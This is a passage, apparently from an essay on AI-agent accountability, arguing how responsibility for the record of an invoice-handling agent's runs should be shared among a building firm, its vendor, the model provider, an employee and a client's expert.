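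Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the whole record, and the building firm is the best candidate because it decided to let an agent handle the invoices, it chose the vendor, and the client has a contract only with the firm. The firm can't inspect the provider's weights, but before the agent's first run it can find out who will keep each part of the record and for how long. If nobody will keep some part, the firm can choose another product or have a person do the step it would have covered.

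A vendor that writes the log should still answer for its completeness, and a model provider for the version name it reports. A small firm has no bargaining power against a large provider, so a legal duty is more realistic than a negotiated contract for the provider's part of the record. The employee should answer only for what she did and saw.

When the client's expert takes over, the fourth principle applies to her as it would to a police investigator. She has to document what she received, from whom and when. Her report should name each missing part of the record and the company that could have kept it.
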